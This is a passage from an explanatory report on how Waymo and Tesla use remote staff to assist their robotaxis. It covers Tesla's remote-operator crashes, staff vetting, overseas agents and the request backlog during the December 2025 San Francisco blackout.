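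McNamara also wrote that Waymo "has not used remote driving". That claim is easier to defend because it covers only what Waymo has done and leaves open whether its staff are able to drive the cars remotely.

### The Santa Monica collision

A federal investigation of a collision in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026, gives a rare outside account of a Waymo agent at work. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its preliminary findings on March 3. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue near an elementary school at about 8:30 a.m. and crossed the street quickly between two stopped vehicles. A Waymo with nobody inside was approaching at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. It braked but hit her with its front right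 side. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

The Waymo stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to move to the curb north of the crash site, where it stayed until the police arrived. The NTSB described no remote involvement before the impact. It had not yet determined the probable cause, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had opened its own investigation on January 28.

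McNamara told Markey that a Waymo should pull over by itself after a collision, but in Santa Monica the car first stopped in the lane, and the NTSB mentioned it moving to the curb only after the agent gave directions. This was not necessarily a fault, because the girl had walked to the east curb, on the right for a car heading north, and pulling over at once might have brought the car closer to her. A person who could see where she was could choose a better time and place to pull over.

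By Waymo's definition, the agent only gave advice, and the ADS steered. But the agent influenced when and where a car moved near an injured child. Markey wants people with this kind of influence to meet the standards for drivers, and his argument is easy to understand in this case.

### Tesla's commands and direct control

Tesla did not say in its February comments what remote operators could make a car do. It cited "safety-critical interventions" as one reason for keeping operators in the United States. The phrase suggests that they do more than answer questions, but Tesla did not explain it.

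Steakley gave the explanation in the letter to Markey on March 26. When the ADS asks for help, an operator can advise the car or change its trajectory or path. Operators can also send these commands:

- Nudge the car forward or backward a short distance at low speed.
- Lock or unlock the doors.
- Reboot the car's systems.
- Change the destination or a waypoint, which is a point on the way there.

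Unlike unlocking a door, the nudge moves the car. Steakley did not explain whether the ADS checks for obstacles before or during the nudge.

Steakley wrote that nobody drives Tesla's cars remotely "under normal operations", but that operators may temporarily take direct control in rare cases, after trying every other available option. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less. If the automated driving system grants access, they can then drive at up to 10 mph.

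Steakley's answer on cybersecurity lists further conditions. The system limits acceleration, verifies the connection quality and confirms that the car is working properly before it accepts commands. It may also withhold some functions, depending on the car's situation. Operators must pass a hardware-based security check to connect. In this answer, direct control can begin "only from a stationary position", which is stricter than the 2 mph in the earlier answer. Steakley did not explain the difference.

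These conditions help an operator's commands reach a working car reliably, but none of them prevents the operator from steering into a wall. Steakley did not say whether the car would still brake for an obstacle while an operator was driving.

Tesla's 10 mph limit makes such mistakes less harmful, but it is five times the speed of Waymo's tool, which gives a car 25 times as much kinetic energy. The communication delay could also matter in a narrow alley. If Tesla's round trip took 300 milliseconds, about as long as Waymo's in the US, a car at 10 mph would travel about 1.3 metres between an obstacle appearing and the operator's command arriving, even if the operator reacted instantly.

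Tesla allows direct control so that an operator can promptly move a car in "a compromising position" without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to move it by hand. This is useful because a stopped car may block other people as well as inconvenience its passenger. Direct control became more relevant on September 3, 2026, when Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), these cars have no permanently attached steering wheel, brake pedal or accelerator. A police officer therefore can't simply get in and drive one away, the way officers moved the Waymo at the Austin shooting.

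### Crashes while a remote operator was in control

Tesla's remote operators had already crashed two cars when Steakley wrote to Markey. The letter mentioned neither crash, although Markey had asked about crashes in which remote assistance played a part. Tesla had reported both to NHTSA but had the descriptions blacked out, so the public could not read them until May 2026. The electric-car news site Electrek described the crashes in *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*, and Alvarez (2026) quoted much of Tesla's wording in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*.

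A third crash followed in Houston in May, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). In October, *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) reported two more crashes that had happened in August.

| Date and place | Speed | Tesla's account | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | 8 mph | The car would not proceed. An operator took over, turned left, drove up a curb and hit a metal fence. | One minor injury, no hospital treatment |
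| January 2026, Austin | About 9 mph | The safety monitor asked for help with navigation. An operator drove straight ahead and hit a temporary construction barricade. | Scraped fender and tyre |
| May 2026, Houston | 2 mph | An operator was getting the car out of a dead-end road. It went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump. | Property damage |
| August 2026, Dallas | About 0.4 mph | The car had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV. An operator moved it forward and it touched the SUV. | Property damage |
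| August 2026, Austin | About 1 mph | An operator was driving through an alley between a utility pole and a dumpster, and hit the dumpster. | Property damage |

Tesla reported no passengers in the two earliest crashes or the two in August. A safety monitor was in the car during the two earliest crashes and was probably the person hurt at the fence.

The total was still five in late November, out of 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes reported since July 2025, according to Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla. Every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, as Lambert emphasized, but this doesn't show how dangerous takeovers are, because a takeover without a collision doesn't produce a crash report. Calculating a crash rate would require the total number of takeovers, which Tesla has not disclosed.

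Remote operators were driving in about one in nine of the reported crashes. If they take over as rarely and briefly as Tesla says, they must drive a far smaller share of the miles, so their crash rate per mile is probably much higher than that of the ADS. Part of the difference arises because they take over when a car is already stuck, often in a tight space. Even a careful driver in the car might have touched the SUV in Dallas, and clearing the street there may have justified contact at less than half a mile per hour.

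The crashes into the fence and the barricade are harder to excuse. Both happened below the 10 mph limit that Tesla later described to Markey, so the limit alone would not have prevented them. If the car's obstacle detection was still active, it did not stop the car in time. The three later crashes happened at much lower speeds, perhaps because Tesla changed its rules or its training, but three cases are too few to be sure.

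Tesla's reports also show how loosely companies can use the word "support". Tesla wrote in its Houston report that the ADS "was being supported remotely", but Electrek noticed that Tesla also listed a remote operator as the type of driver, which it had not done before. It did the same for both August crashes. According to Motorhead, Tesla recorded its ADS as "verified engaged" in all five reports, even though it described a person driving.

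Waymo's 2 mph tool is a weaker match for the Houston situation than the almost exact one Electrek described. A car moving a short distance at fixed steering angles can reach the shoulder beside it, but it would have difficulty getting out of a dead-end road.

### The dispute over "advice, not control"

Waymo bases its case on SAE International's definitions, which separate remote assistance from remote driving. The NTSB used the SAE definition of remote assistance in its findings on Santa Monica. Citing the industry's best-practice document, Aurora added that in remote assistance only the automated driving system determines how to carry out a suggestion safely. McNamara called the distinction "fundamental to our safety model" and wrote that Waymo had avoided remote driving because latency affects it far more than it affects remote assistance.

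Koopman accepts that Waymo's staff "aren't full teleoperators" but maintains that they are drivers "in a very real sense". His main example is a person telling the car what colour a traffic light is. He wrote that this had played a part in a reported Waymo mishap.

After the Senate hearing, Koopman responded to a Waymo help page that says the car, when in autonomous mode, "is responsible for its own driving at all times". He said that a car asking a person for help may not really be in autonomous mode, and that a car cannot be legally responsible because it isn't a legal person. He is right about the law, but Waymo may have meant only that its software does the driving, and the legal point does not refute that.

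The distinction between advice and control matters a great deal for collisions with objects. The operator in Austin could apparently drive into a fence without the car preventing it. If a Waymo agent suggested a path through a fence, the car would hit it only if the ADS also failed to notice the fence. Motorhead found no case of a remote operator driving at the time of a crash in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies that don't drive cars remotely can hardly have such crashes. A fairer comparison would count the crashes that followed bad advice. Someone could attempt this for Zoox at least, which told Markey that its public crash reports would mention any role its remote staff had played.

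Limiting remote staff to advice gives much less protection against mistakes about traffic rules, such as the colour of the light in Koopman's example. If an agent mistakes red for green, the ADS may still brake for crossing traffic, but the car will already have run the light. Markey and Koopman's case is strongest here, because a remote adviser who is drunk, exhausted or unfamiliar with local signs can cause such a violation without touching the controls.

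The distinction also affects security. Aurora argued that because its trucks have no remote control of steering, brakes or accelerator, hackers cannot drive them either. Hackers who took over a system that accepts only advice could send harmful suggestions, but the ADS could reject many of them. Tesla's system lets remote staff control the car directly. Its 10 mph limit should prevent the high-speed attacks that Markey fears, provided the limit still holds after someone breaks into the system. Steakley called the limit "enforced" but did not explain whether the car or a computer in the operations centre enforces it.

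It is more useful to ask whether the ADS checks every movement for obstacles and can refuse to make it than whether the company calls the remote input "advice." By Waymo's account, its ADS does both with path suggestions. Tesla's ADS does not seem to do both under direct control, at least judging by the collisions with the fence and the barricade. Neither McNamara nor Steakley disclosed enough to show whether the ADS does both with Waymo's 2 mph tool or Tesla's nudge.

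## Who the remote staff are and how they are vetted

At the Senate hearing on February 4, Peña had no figure for how many of Waymo's remote staff worked abroad. McNamara supplied one on February 17. About 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. About half of the agents work in two cities in the Philippines, and the rest work in Arizona and Michigan. The whole Event Response Team is in the United States.

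### How many people fill 70 posts

Waymo's figure of 70 counts only the agents on duty at any one time. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, so 70 posts take 11,760 hours. At 40 hours a week each, that requires at least 294 agents, about 147 of them in the Philippines. The true total is probably higher, because agents also take holidays, fall ill and attend training. If these took up 15% of their paid time, Waymo would need nearly 350.

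Waymo probably varies the number of agents on duty throughout the day, since McNamara wrote that it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing. If 70 is an average, the calculation still works.

McNamara did not say how many of the American half belong to the Event Response Team, whose members can handle a collision or talk to the police. The American half has about 35 people on duty at once, so the team has at most that many, and probably fewer.

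Waymo has employed this kind of team since at least 2018, when its *Getting ready for more early riders in Phoenix* listed fleet response as one of four teams at the company's operations centre in Chandler, Arizona. The service has grown quickly since McNamara's letter. Waymo had paid service in six cities in February 2026, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that it was deploying cars to 15 US cities by August. Waymo does not appear to have updated its staff numbers or its list of centres since the letter. Outsiders can't estimate the current staff by scaling up the 70 in proportion to the fleet, because McNamara wrote that requests grow more slowly than miles.

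### Tesla's two centres

Tesla gave no staff numbers in either of its documents. It said in February that its remote operators were in Austin, with a backup group in the Bay Area. They had to hold US driver's licences and pass "extensive background checks and drug and alcohol testing".

When Markey asked how many operators worked at each centre, Steakley replied in March with only the locations, narrowing "the Bay Area" to Palo Alto. Tesla's robotaxi fleet was far smaller than Waymo's, so it may have needed only a few operators at a time. But without the numbers, nobody outside Tesla can work out how many cars each operator supports, or whether Palo Alto could take over if the Austin centre failed.

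### Employees and contractors

All of Tesla's remote operators are Tesla employees, according to Steakley. Aurora's specialists are also employees, and can receive bonuses and shares. Waymo relies at least partly on contractors. McNamara wrote that Waymo oversees its Philippine agents through "vendor partners with direct Waymo supervision", but did not name the vendors. Waymo has also advertised for a *Global Service Delivery Program Lead*, who would report to its head of fleet response and advise on hiring vendors, expanding their work and replacing them.

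*Waymo’s Remote Operations Strategy Highlights Why the Philippines is a Critical Hub* (2026), a CleanTechnica article, describes Waymo's contractor in the Philippines, an outsourcing company. CleanTechnica's journalists located the company with help from local sources and withheld its name to protect those sources. They reported that the agents include people who have worked with vehicle systems, mapping and driver assistance, and that Waymo chose the country for its data protection law, internet connections and skilled workers "rather than traditional outsourcing economics".

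The evidence for that last point is weak. CleanTechnica relied on anonymous sources and on the outsourcing industry's trade association, whose members have an interest in presenting the country as more than a source of cheap labour. The article has no pay figures, which would be the obvious way to test the claim.

Some of Waymo's American agents may work for a contractor too. In May 2026 TaskUs, an outsourcing company with offices in the United States and the Philippines, advertised for a "fleet response team member" to assist autonomous vehicles in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Austin. The notice doesn't name Waymo, but Waymo operated in all four cities and had long called its own team "fleet response". The job includes helping vehicles deal with blocked streets, narrow lanes and private driveways, which are similar to the situations in Waymo's 2024 explainer.

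Two other job notices strengthen the link between TaskUs and Waymo. TaskUs' *Autonomous Vehicle Support Specialist* (2025) advertised a job in Novi, Michigan, where the agent in the Santa Monica collision worked. The company has also advertised for a *Waymo Team Lead-3* to run a dispatch team that supports autonomous vehicles. TaskUs therefore probably supplies some of Waymo's staff in Michigan, but the notices don't show that it is the unnamed contractor in the Philippines.

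The TaskUs notices don't fully match McNamara's letter. He told Markey that Waymo requires at least five years with a clean driving record, but TaskUs asked for two years of driving experience in 2025 and three in 2026. These can both be true only if the five "clean" years may include years before the applicant could drive. TaskUs also listed monitoring vehicles and intervening to avoid hazards as duties, whereas McNamara wrote that agents don't watch particular cars. Job adverts are often loosely worded, so the letter is the better guide to the work.

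In April 2026 TaskUs was also advertising for emergency response specialists, preferably with at least six months of experience in 911 call handling or similar work. Applicants had to be able to calm tense situations and speak English and Spanish well. This notice doesn't name Waymo either. The job resembles the work of the Event Response Team, except that these specialists would also recover cars in person.

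TaskUs offered at least $23 an hour for the ordinary support job, or about $48,000 a year for full-time work, with health insurance and paid leave. Waymo has not published what the agents in the Philippines earn or how secure their jobs are. Carter hinted that cost-cutting was a motive for using staff abroad, which is plausible. On its page *Autonomous Vehicle Operations*, TaskUs promises robotaxi companies a lower cost per mile. But without Philippine pay figures, nobody outside the companies can calculate how much Waymo saves.

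### Licences, training and tests

The table compares what the two companies told Markey about their staff.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Valid licence; a Philippine one for agents there | US licence, held for at least three years |
| Driving record | Clean for at least five years | Clean, with no period given |
| English | At least level B2 for agents in the Philippines | No requirement given |
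| Training | Lectures, shadowing, simulations and supervised live work | Classroom and behind-the-wheel training, then simulated cases |
| Certification | A test for each type of request | Sign-off by a team lead |
| Retraining | Every six months, and after mistakes | When an audit finds a gap in knowledge |
| Shifts | Typically nine hours | Typically 7.5 hours of active work, on at most five days in a row |
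| Breaks | Agents can log out when tired | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 minutes for lunch |
| Random drug and alcohol tests | 45% of agents every three months | Yes, but no rate given |

B2 is the fourth of six levels on a European scale of language ability. A person at that level can usually hold a fluent conversation and follow a fairly complex text. This should be enough to read "road closed" on a sign, but perhaps not always to understand a police officer shouting over a siren. The lower standard is easier to defend because McNamara assigned dealings with the police to the American team.

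Tesla trains its operators behind the wheel, which makes sense because they may have to drive. Waymo trains agents on playbacks of real events, which is closer to answering questions about a video. It also tests applicants' colour vision and spatial recognition, which an agent would need to identify a traffic light or judge a gap between cones.

Waymo certifies agents by task. Each agent's account opens only the features the agent has qualified to use, and agents can't change these permissions themselves. A mistake leads to "instant decertification", and the agent has to complete remedial training before handling live requests again. Tesla audits randomly selected cases and takes an operator off duty for coaching if an audit reveals a gap.

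Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time. Speed matters when a car is blocking a street, but an agent who takes another ten seconds to study a confusing scene will have a longer handling time. McNamara did not explain how Waymo weighs correctness against speed.

The companies differ most on driver's licences. Senator Edward J. Markey's office reported that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies where a substantial share of remote staff had no US driver's licence. A few of Motional's remote staff had none because of a physical disability. Markey's office treated this as a minor exception, but it shows that Motional believes a person can advise a car well without being able to drive one.

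A licence shows that the holder once passed a test on the rules of the road, and it gives the employer a driving record to check. Aurora emphasized the record, saying the licence lets it exclude applicants with a history of serious offences. A Philippine licence can also give Waymo a record to check, although McNamara did not describe how complete those records are. The licence does not show that the holder knows American rules, so Waymo has to teach those rules.

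Waymo also has to teach its American agents some rules, since someone with a Michigan licence may be helping a car in San Francisco, but American states share far more rules with one another than with the Philippines. Markey's office reasonably objects that a foreign licence is no substitute for an American exam, though Waymo could meet the objection by giving its agents an equivalent exam. McNamara wrote that agents are trained on local road rules, but did not say whether they must pass a separate test on them.

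### Shifts and fatigue

McNamara's examples of nine-hour shifts run from 5 a.m. to 2 p.m., 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. and 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. Each overlaps the next by an hour. Because each request is short and the software assigns it to whoever is free, a tired agent can log out without leaving a car unsupervised, which is an advantage over monitoring a fixed group of cars. But McNamara did not mention compulsory breaks or a limit on consecutive working days, and an agent may not notice that they are tired.

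Other companies use quite different schedules. Aurora has 12-hour day and night shifts, with three or four working days a week. May Mobility's assistants do just under seven hours of active work, with a lunch break and a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Before each shift, they answer questions about whether they are rested and sober, and a manager assesses them. May Mobility's limits look safer than Aurora's, but Aurora has to cover the night, while May Mobility operates mostly during the day.

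Tesla's policy on fatigue could discourage operators from reporting it. Steakley wrote that operators who report fatigue don't have to continue working, but also that "drowsy or fatigued driving" leads to immediate removal from duty and possibly dismissal. An operator who feels tired halfway through a shift might wonder which rule applies. Aurora and May Mobility told Markey that they do not punish staff for reporting fatigue. Tesla also uses software that detects inattention, which could catch some operators who don't report their fatigue.

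None of the companies published data on how well these measures work. In *Powering Driverless Cars to Navigate Roads Safely*, TaskUs claims that a fatigue programme improved the accuracy and consistency of a remote team it built for an unnamed autonomous vehicle company, but the public summary gives no figures.

### How often Waymo tests for drugs and alcohol

Waymo was the only company that gave Markey a rate for random drug and alcohol testing. It tests 45% of its agents every three months. It also tests people when it hires them and when it reasonably suspects drug or alcohol use.

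An agent has a 55% chance of not being picked for a random test in a given quarter. If each quarter's draw is independent, the chance of not being picked all year is 0.55⁴, or about 9%. Out of 294 agents, about 27 would go a year without a random test. Waymo could reduce this to zero by first choosing agents it had not tested recently, but agents could then predict their next test more easily, so the tests would deter them less.

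The average agent would take 1.8 random tests a year. A random test can't show whether an agent was sober on other days, so supervisors have to notice impairment during a shift. Steakley wrote that Tesla trains them to recognise it.

Tesla tests at random too, and after accidents, but the two programmes are hard to compare without a testing rate. Nuro wrote that it tests its staff regularly under rules modelled on those of the US Department of Transportation. Aurora tests applicants and anyone its managers suspect, but did not mention random tests to Markey.

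### The argument over staff abroad

Markey, Carter and Tesla all object to remote staff outside the United States. They are mainly concerned about the staff's knowledge of local roads, security and the reach of American law. Markey's office also objects to the longer signal delay, though this is a small part of the total wait for an answer.

Local knowledge plausibly helps remote staff, but working in the same country as the cars does not guarantee it. Tesla's operators in Palo Alto support a service in Texas, and Waymo's agents in Michigan help cars in California. Tesla prefers operators who know local driving laws and have worked in ride-hailing, which is probably more useful than only being based in the US.

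None of the three critics produced a case in which an agent made a mistake because they were in the Philippines. Neither the crash Carter cited nor the San Francisco outage Tesla cited was such a case. Markey's office cited the Waymo that passed a school bus in Austin after an agent gave it incorrect information. The office asked whether that agent held a US licence but did not answer the question.

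Markey's office argued that overseas centres might be subject to foreign laws and standards instead of American rules on cybersecurity and data protection. CleanTechnica's sources presented Philippine law as an attraction because the country has had a comprehensive data privacy act since 2012. The two views are compatible, since the Philippines may protect data well but still make it harder for American authorities to investigate what happened to the data.

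Waymo's safeguards make a breach less likely in any country. Agents use company devices with hardware-based authentication and can't bring personal electronics onto the operations floor. These measures would help against an agent who wants to photograph a screen or an outsider with a stolen password. They would help less if a government or criminal group pressured the contractor itself. Neither Markey nor Carter provided evidence that such pressure had occurred.

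The Office of Representative Buddy Carter raised a better legal point, that an agent abroad may never face consequences in the United States for a reckless decision. American courts can still hold Waymo responsible, and Waymo can dismiss the agent or drop the vendor. But investigators may find it harder to interview a witness in the Philippines than one in Michigan, and McNamara did not explain how Waymo would make such a witness available to them.

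Carter also asked whether foreign staff can see or hear passengers. McNamara's list of simple tasks includes checking whether a car is occupied or clean, which suggests that some agents see pictures of the cabin. He did not say whether agents in the Philippines do these checks or whether any agent can hear conversations. By contrast, Motional told Markey that its agents have no access to interior cameras or sound.

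Waymo defends its overseas centres mainly as a way to provide support around the clock and to have spare sites if one fails. Because 9 p.m. in Phoenix is noon the next day in Manila, agents there can cover the American night during their afternoon and should be more alert than people working through the night in Arizona. However, McNamara did not say which hours the Philippine agents work.

Neither benefit requires a foreign centre. Aurora provides support day and night from Texas and Pennsylvania, and Tesla and Zoox also have more than one centre in the United States. A centre on another continent gives extra protection against nationwide problems, such as a network failure. It may also be cheaper, but McNamara did not mention cost. He wrote instead that the number of remote agents "pales in comparison" to the local jobs Waymo creates for mechanics, electricians and others.

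Finally, Waymo argues that agents abroad have a limited role because they only give advice and don't handle emergencies. This is persuasive for collisions, where the American team takes over, but less so for questions like the one in Koopman's traffic light example.

Waymo scores its agents' answers for correctness, so it could address much of the criticism about local knowledge by comparing the error rates of agents in Michigan and the Philippines on the same types of request. If the rates were similar, the lack of a US licence would matter much less. McNamara gave Markey no error rates for any of the four centres.

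## When requests outnumber staff: the San Francisco power outage

About 70 agents can support some 3,000 cars because few cars usually need help at the same moment. On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Many Waymos sent the same request from different intersections at once, agents fell behind, and some of the cars waited at the lights until an agent responded.

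### Hour by hour

In January, Judge Mason asked the companies in the CPUC proceeding about the outage. Waymo (2026) answered on January 30. San Francisco replied two weeks later with *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which includes times from the fire department and the 911 dispatchers. The table combines both accounts.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
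| From 12 p.m. | The first traffic lights go dark. Waymo's cars continue to carry passengers. | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it. | SFMTA |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power. | Waymo |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests rise well above the usual number, and answers take longer. | Waymo |
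| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo on the way. It arrives 40 minutes late. | SFMTA |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a burning building. A Waymo blocks one of their units on Grant Avenue. | SFMTA |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and hurries to park its cars or bring them back. | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of trouble with autonomous vehicles than at any other time that day. | SFMTA |

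Waymo resumed service the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

Waymo wrote that its cars had no notable problems with dark signals in the first hours, but firefighters had to move one at about 2:20 p.m. That car may have stopped for a reason other than the dark signals, such as the emergency scene itself. Waymo did not explain why requests rose sharply around 5 p.m. The sun had set just before then, so darkness may have made the intersections harder to interpret.

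Fortune quoted Koopman calling the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble, which by Waymo's timeline was almost an hour before it did. That would probably have helped, but after a suspension, empty cars still have to drive to a parking space or depot, perhaps past more dark signals, which may be why the city's reports peaked after 5:55.

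### Why the cars asked and then waited

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the following week. But the ADS sometimes sent an agent a request to confirm that the car should go. Waymo had introduced this check during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution".

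The caution makes sense for a single light. A signal that looks dark may be working but hidden by glare or a truck, and a car that treats a working red light as a stop sign could drive into cross traffic. A person can usually tell within seconds whether the light is working. But when a third of a city loses power, the same rule produces requests at many intersections within the same few hours.

In its January filing, Waymo wrote that cars in this situation "wait until their requests are addressed" by agents. This seems to conflict with McNamara's statement to Markey 18 days later that the ADS resolves most requests by itself. If the ADS had resolved most requests about dark signals by itself on December 20, slow answers from agents would have mattered little.

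The two statements are compatible if McNamara was describing an average over all requests. A dark traffic signal, unlike a delivery van, doesn't go away while the car waits, and the January filing suggests that the car could not withdraw its request. An average over all requests is therefore a poor guide to a blackout, when the requests that pile up are the ones that waiting doesn't resolve.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, also argued that a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, may belong at SAE Level 3. At that level the system drives, but a human must be ready to take over when prompted. Level 3 fits better than Koopman's suggestion of Level 2, but not exactly, because the remote agent sends an answer and doesn't take over the driving. Smith has pushed for years for the SAE standard to set a minimum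 for what counts as a minimal risk condition, and cars pausing at intersections during a blackout are a good reason to set one.

### How a backlog forms

A queue grows when requests arrive faster than agents can answer them. The following example is invented, because Waymo has not disclosed how many requests its cars sent that evening, how many agents were on duty, or how long each answer took.

Suppose that 70 agents need 30 seconds for each request. Together they clear 140 requests a minute. If 200 arrive every minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute:

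- After 5 minutes, 300 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait just over two minutes.
- After 10 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait about 4.3 minutes.

The wait keeps growing even though the agents work no slower than before, and delays continue after the surge ends. If arrivals then fell to 100 a minute, the agents would need another 15 minutes to clear the 600 waiting requests.

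The backlog in this example couldn't keep growing at the same rate for long. After an hour, 3,600 requests would be waiting, more than four times the number of Waymos that drove in the outage area that day, and a car already waiting for an answer is unlikely to send the same request again. On the other hand, agents may need more than 30 seconds to judge a crowded intersection at night, which would make the backlog grow faster. At 45 seconds each, the same 70 people would clear only about 93 requests a minute.

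The order in which agents answer requests also matters. Before Waymo had explained the delays, Smith suspected that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests were inadequate, and that this could make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If an agent answers the second car in a line while the first is still waiting, the second remains stuck and may need a new answer by the time the first one moves. Smith also raised the possibility that agents answered but the cars rejected the advice. Waymo's account of a backlog doesn't rule this out for some of the cars.

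### What the 1,593 stops mean

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos spent time in the outage area. They logged 1,593 stoppage events, which the CPUC defines as stops of 120 seconds or more in which an autonomous vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. That averages almost two per car and adds up to at least 53 hours stopped. Mason had asked how long the stoppages lasted, but Waymo gave no durations, so the total could be far higher.

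These are stops, not cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, mixed up the two when it wrote that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled.

According to Waymo, the car continued on its way after over 96% of the stops, "driving fully autonomously", though it may have needed an agent's answer first. In the remaining cases, somebody had to retrieve the car. SFCTA counted at least 63 retrievals, which agrees with Waymo's percentage. Waymo pointed out that some of those cars were parked out of the way of traffic.

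Waymo also warned that not all the stops happened at dark signals. Erratic drivers, congestion, or a stationary vehicle ahead may have caused some of them. It added that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain that the car needed the help it received. Both caveats are reasonable, and they mean that the count can't show how many cars blocked a street because of a dark signal. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, the cars would have made at least three-quarters of the 7,000 crossings without stopping for help. They therefore handled most dark signals well. But one stationary car can block a street for everyone behind it, so the failures did more harm than their share of the crossings suggests.

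The city's records, by contrast, can miss incidents because busy staff don't stop to write reports. SFMTA still found 42 separate incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymos blocked public transport, in one case delaying a vehicle by 41 minutes. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars by hand, but the city had documented at least four in which they moved autonomous vehicles.

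Waymo at first refused to disclose the number of stoppages. At a CPUC conference on January 9, its representative Jack Stoddard cited trade secrets, which drew some skeptical chuckles from the audience, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later Waymo voluntarily disclosed the number, but still claimed confidentiality for the stoppage data in its quarterly reports. The trade secret argument was weak for this number because a competitor could learn little from one day's total. San Francisco also wants the durations and locations of the stoppages so it can plan for the next emergency.

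### The hotline had a queue too

When a Waymo is in the way, firefighters first try hand signals and then talk to the company through the car's speaker. If Waymo's staff can't reposition the car, they may release it for a firefighter to drive. Dispatchers can also call Waymo's hotline for first responders. Everything except the hand signals depends on someone at Waymo being available.

Between roughly 3 and 8 p.m. on December 20, dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes altogether, and dispatchers spent most of that time on hold because nobody was free to answer. One call lasted 53 minutes. They were also handling about 40% more 911 calls than on an average day, most of them unrelated to robotaxis. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually asked Waymo's chief executive to take the cars off the streets, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco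 over past failures*.

The hotline had also failed before the blackout, so the scale of the outage can't be the whole explanation. During an emergency on June 8, 2025, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

SFMTA wrote that the effects of stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the outage itself, and that it was more concerned about larger fleets and larger disasters in the future. Koopman had the same worry and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. Waymo told the CPUC that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue that the rulemaking should address, which is difficult to accept given that an ambulance had arrived 40 minutes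 late.

### Tesla's comparison

Tesla told the CPUC in January that the outage had not affected its California cars, which had completed every ride without interruption. Tesla credited the training of its software, which treats dark signals as four-way stops. Waymo's cars follow the same rule. The important difference was the driver in every Tesla, who could override the software at any time without anyone's confirmation.

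Tesla's record that day therefore doesn't show how its remote operators would cope with hundreds of simultaneous requests. Tesla also did not disclose how often its drivers had to take over, which might have shown how well the software performed.

In its February comments, Tesla wrote that Waymo had "conceded" that requests exceeded what its remote staff could handle. In its own filing, Waymo said only that requests were markedly higher and responses slower than usual. Tesla's inference was still fair. According to KTVU, Waymo was telling the city by March that too many requests had caused the cars to stop.

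### Waymo's fixes

The most useful fix reduces the number of requests. Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more evidence that a signal that looks dark really is dark. In the invented example, cutting requests by 30%, from 200 to 140 a minute, would stop the queue from growing. The change gives up some of the original caution, because cars in a marked region will cross more often without a person checking.

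Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. The alert addresses Koopman's criticism most directly, because it should let the company suspend service or move cars sooner.

Waymo apologised at a March 2 hearing of a Board of Supervisors committee. It described more training for hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first, and Waymo's Sam Cooper told the supervisors that it now keeps a line of communication open during large events. But according to SFCTA, Waymo would not say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond. It also declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, although a rough ratio can be calculated from the figures McNamara had sent Markey two weeks earlier.

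The blackout marking and the alert both deal with dark traffic signals. An earthquake would also prompt requests about rubble or cracked roads, which a marking for power cuts would do little to reduce. Triage and spare staff would help in any emergency, but Waymo disclosed the least about these.

### Later stoppages in 2026

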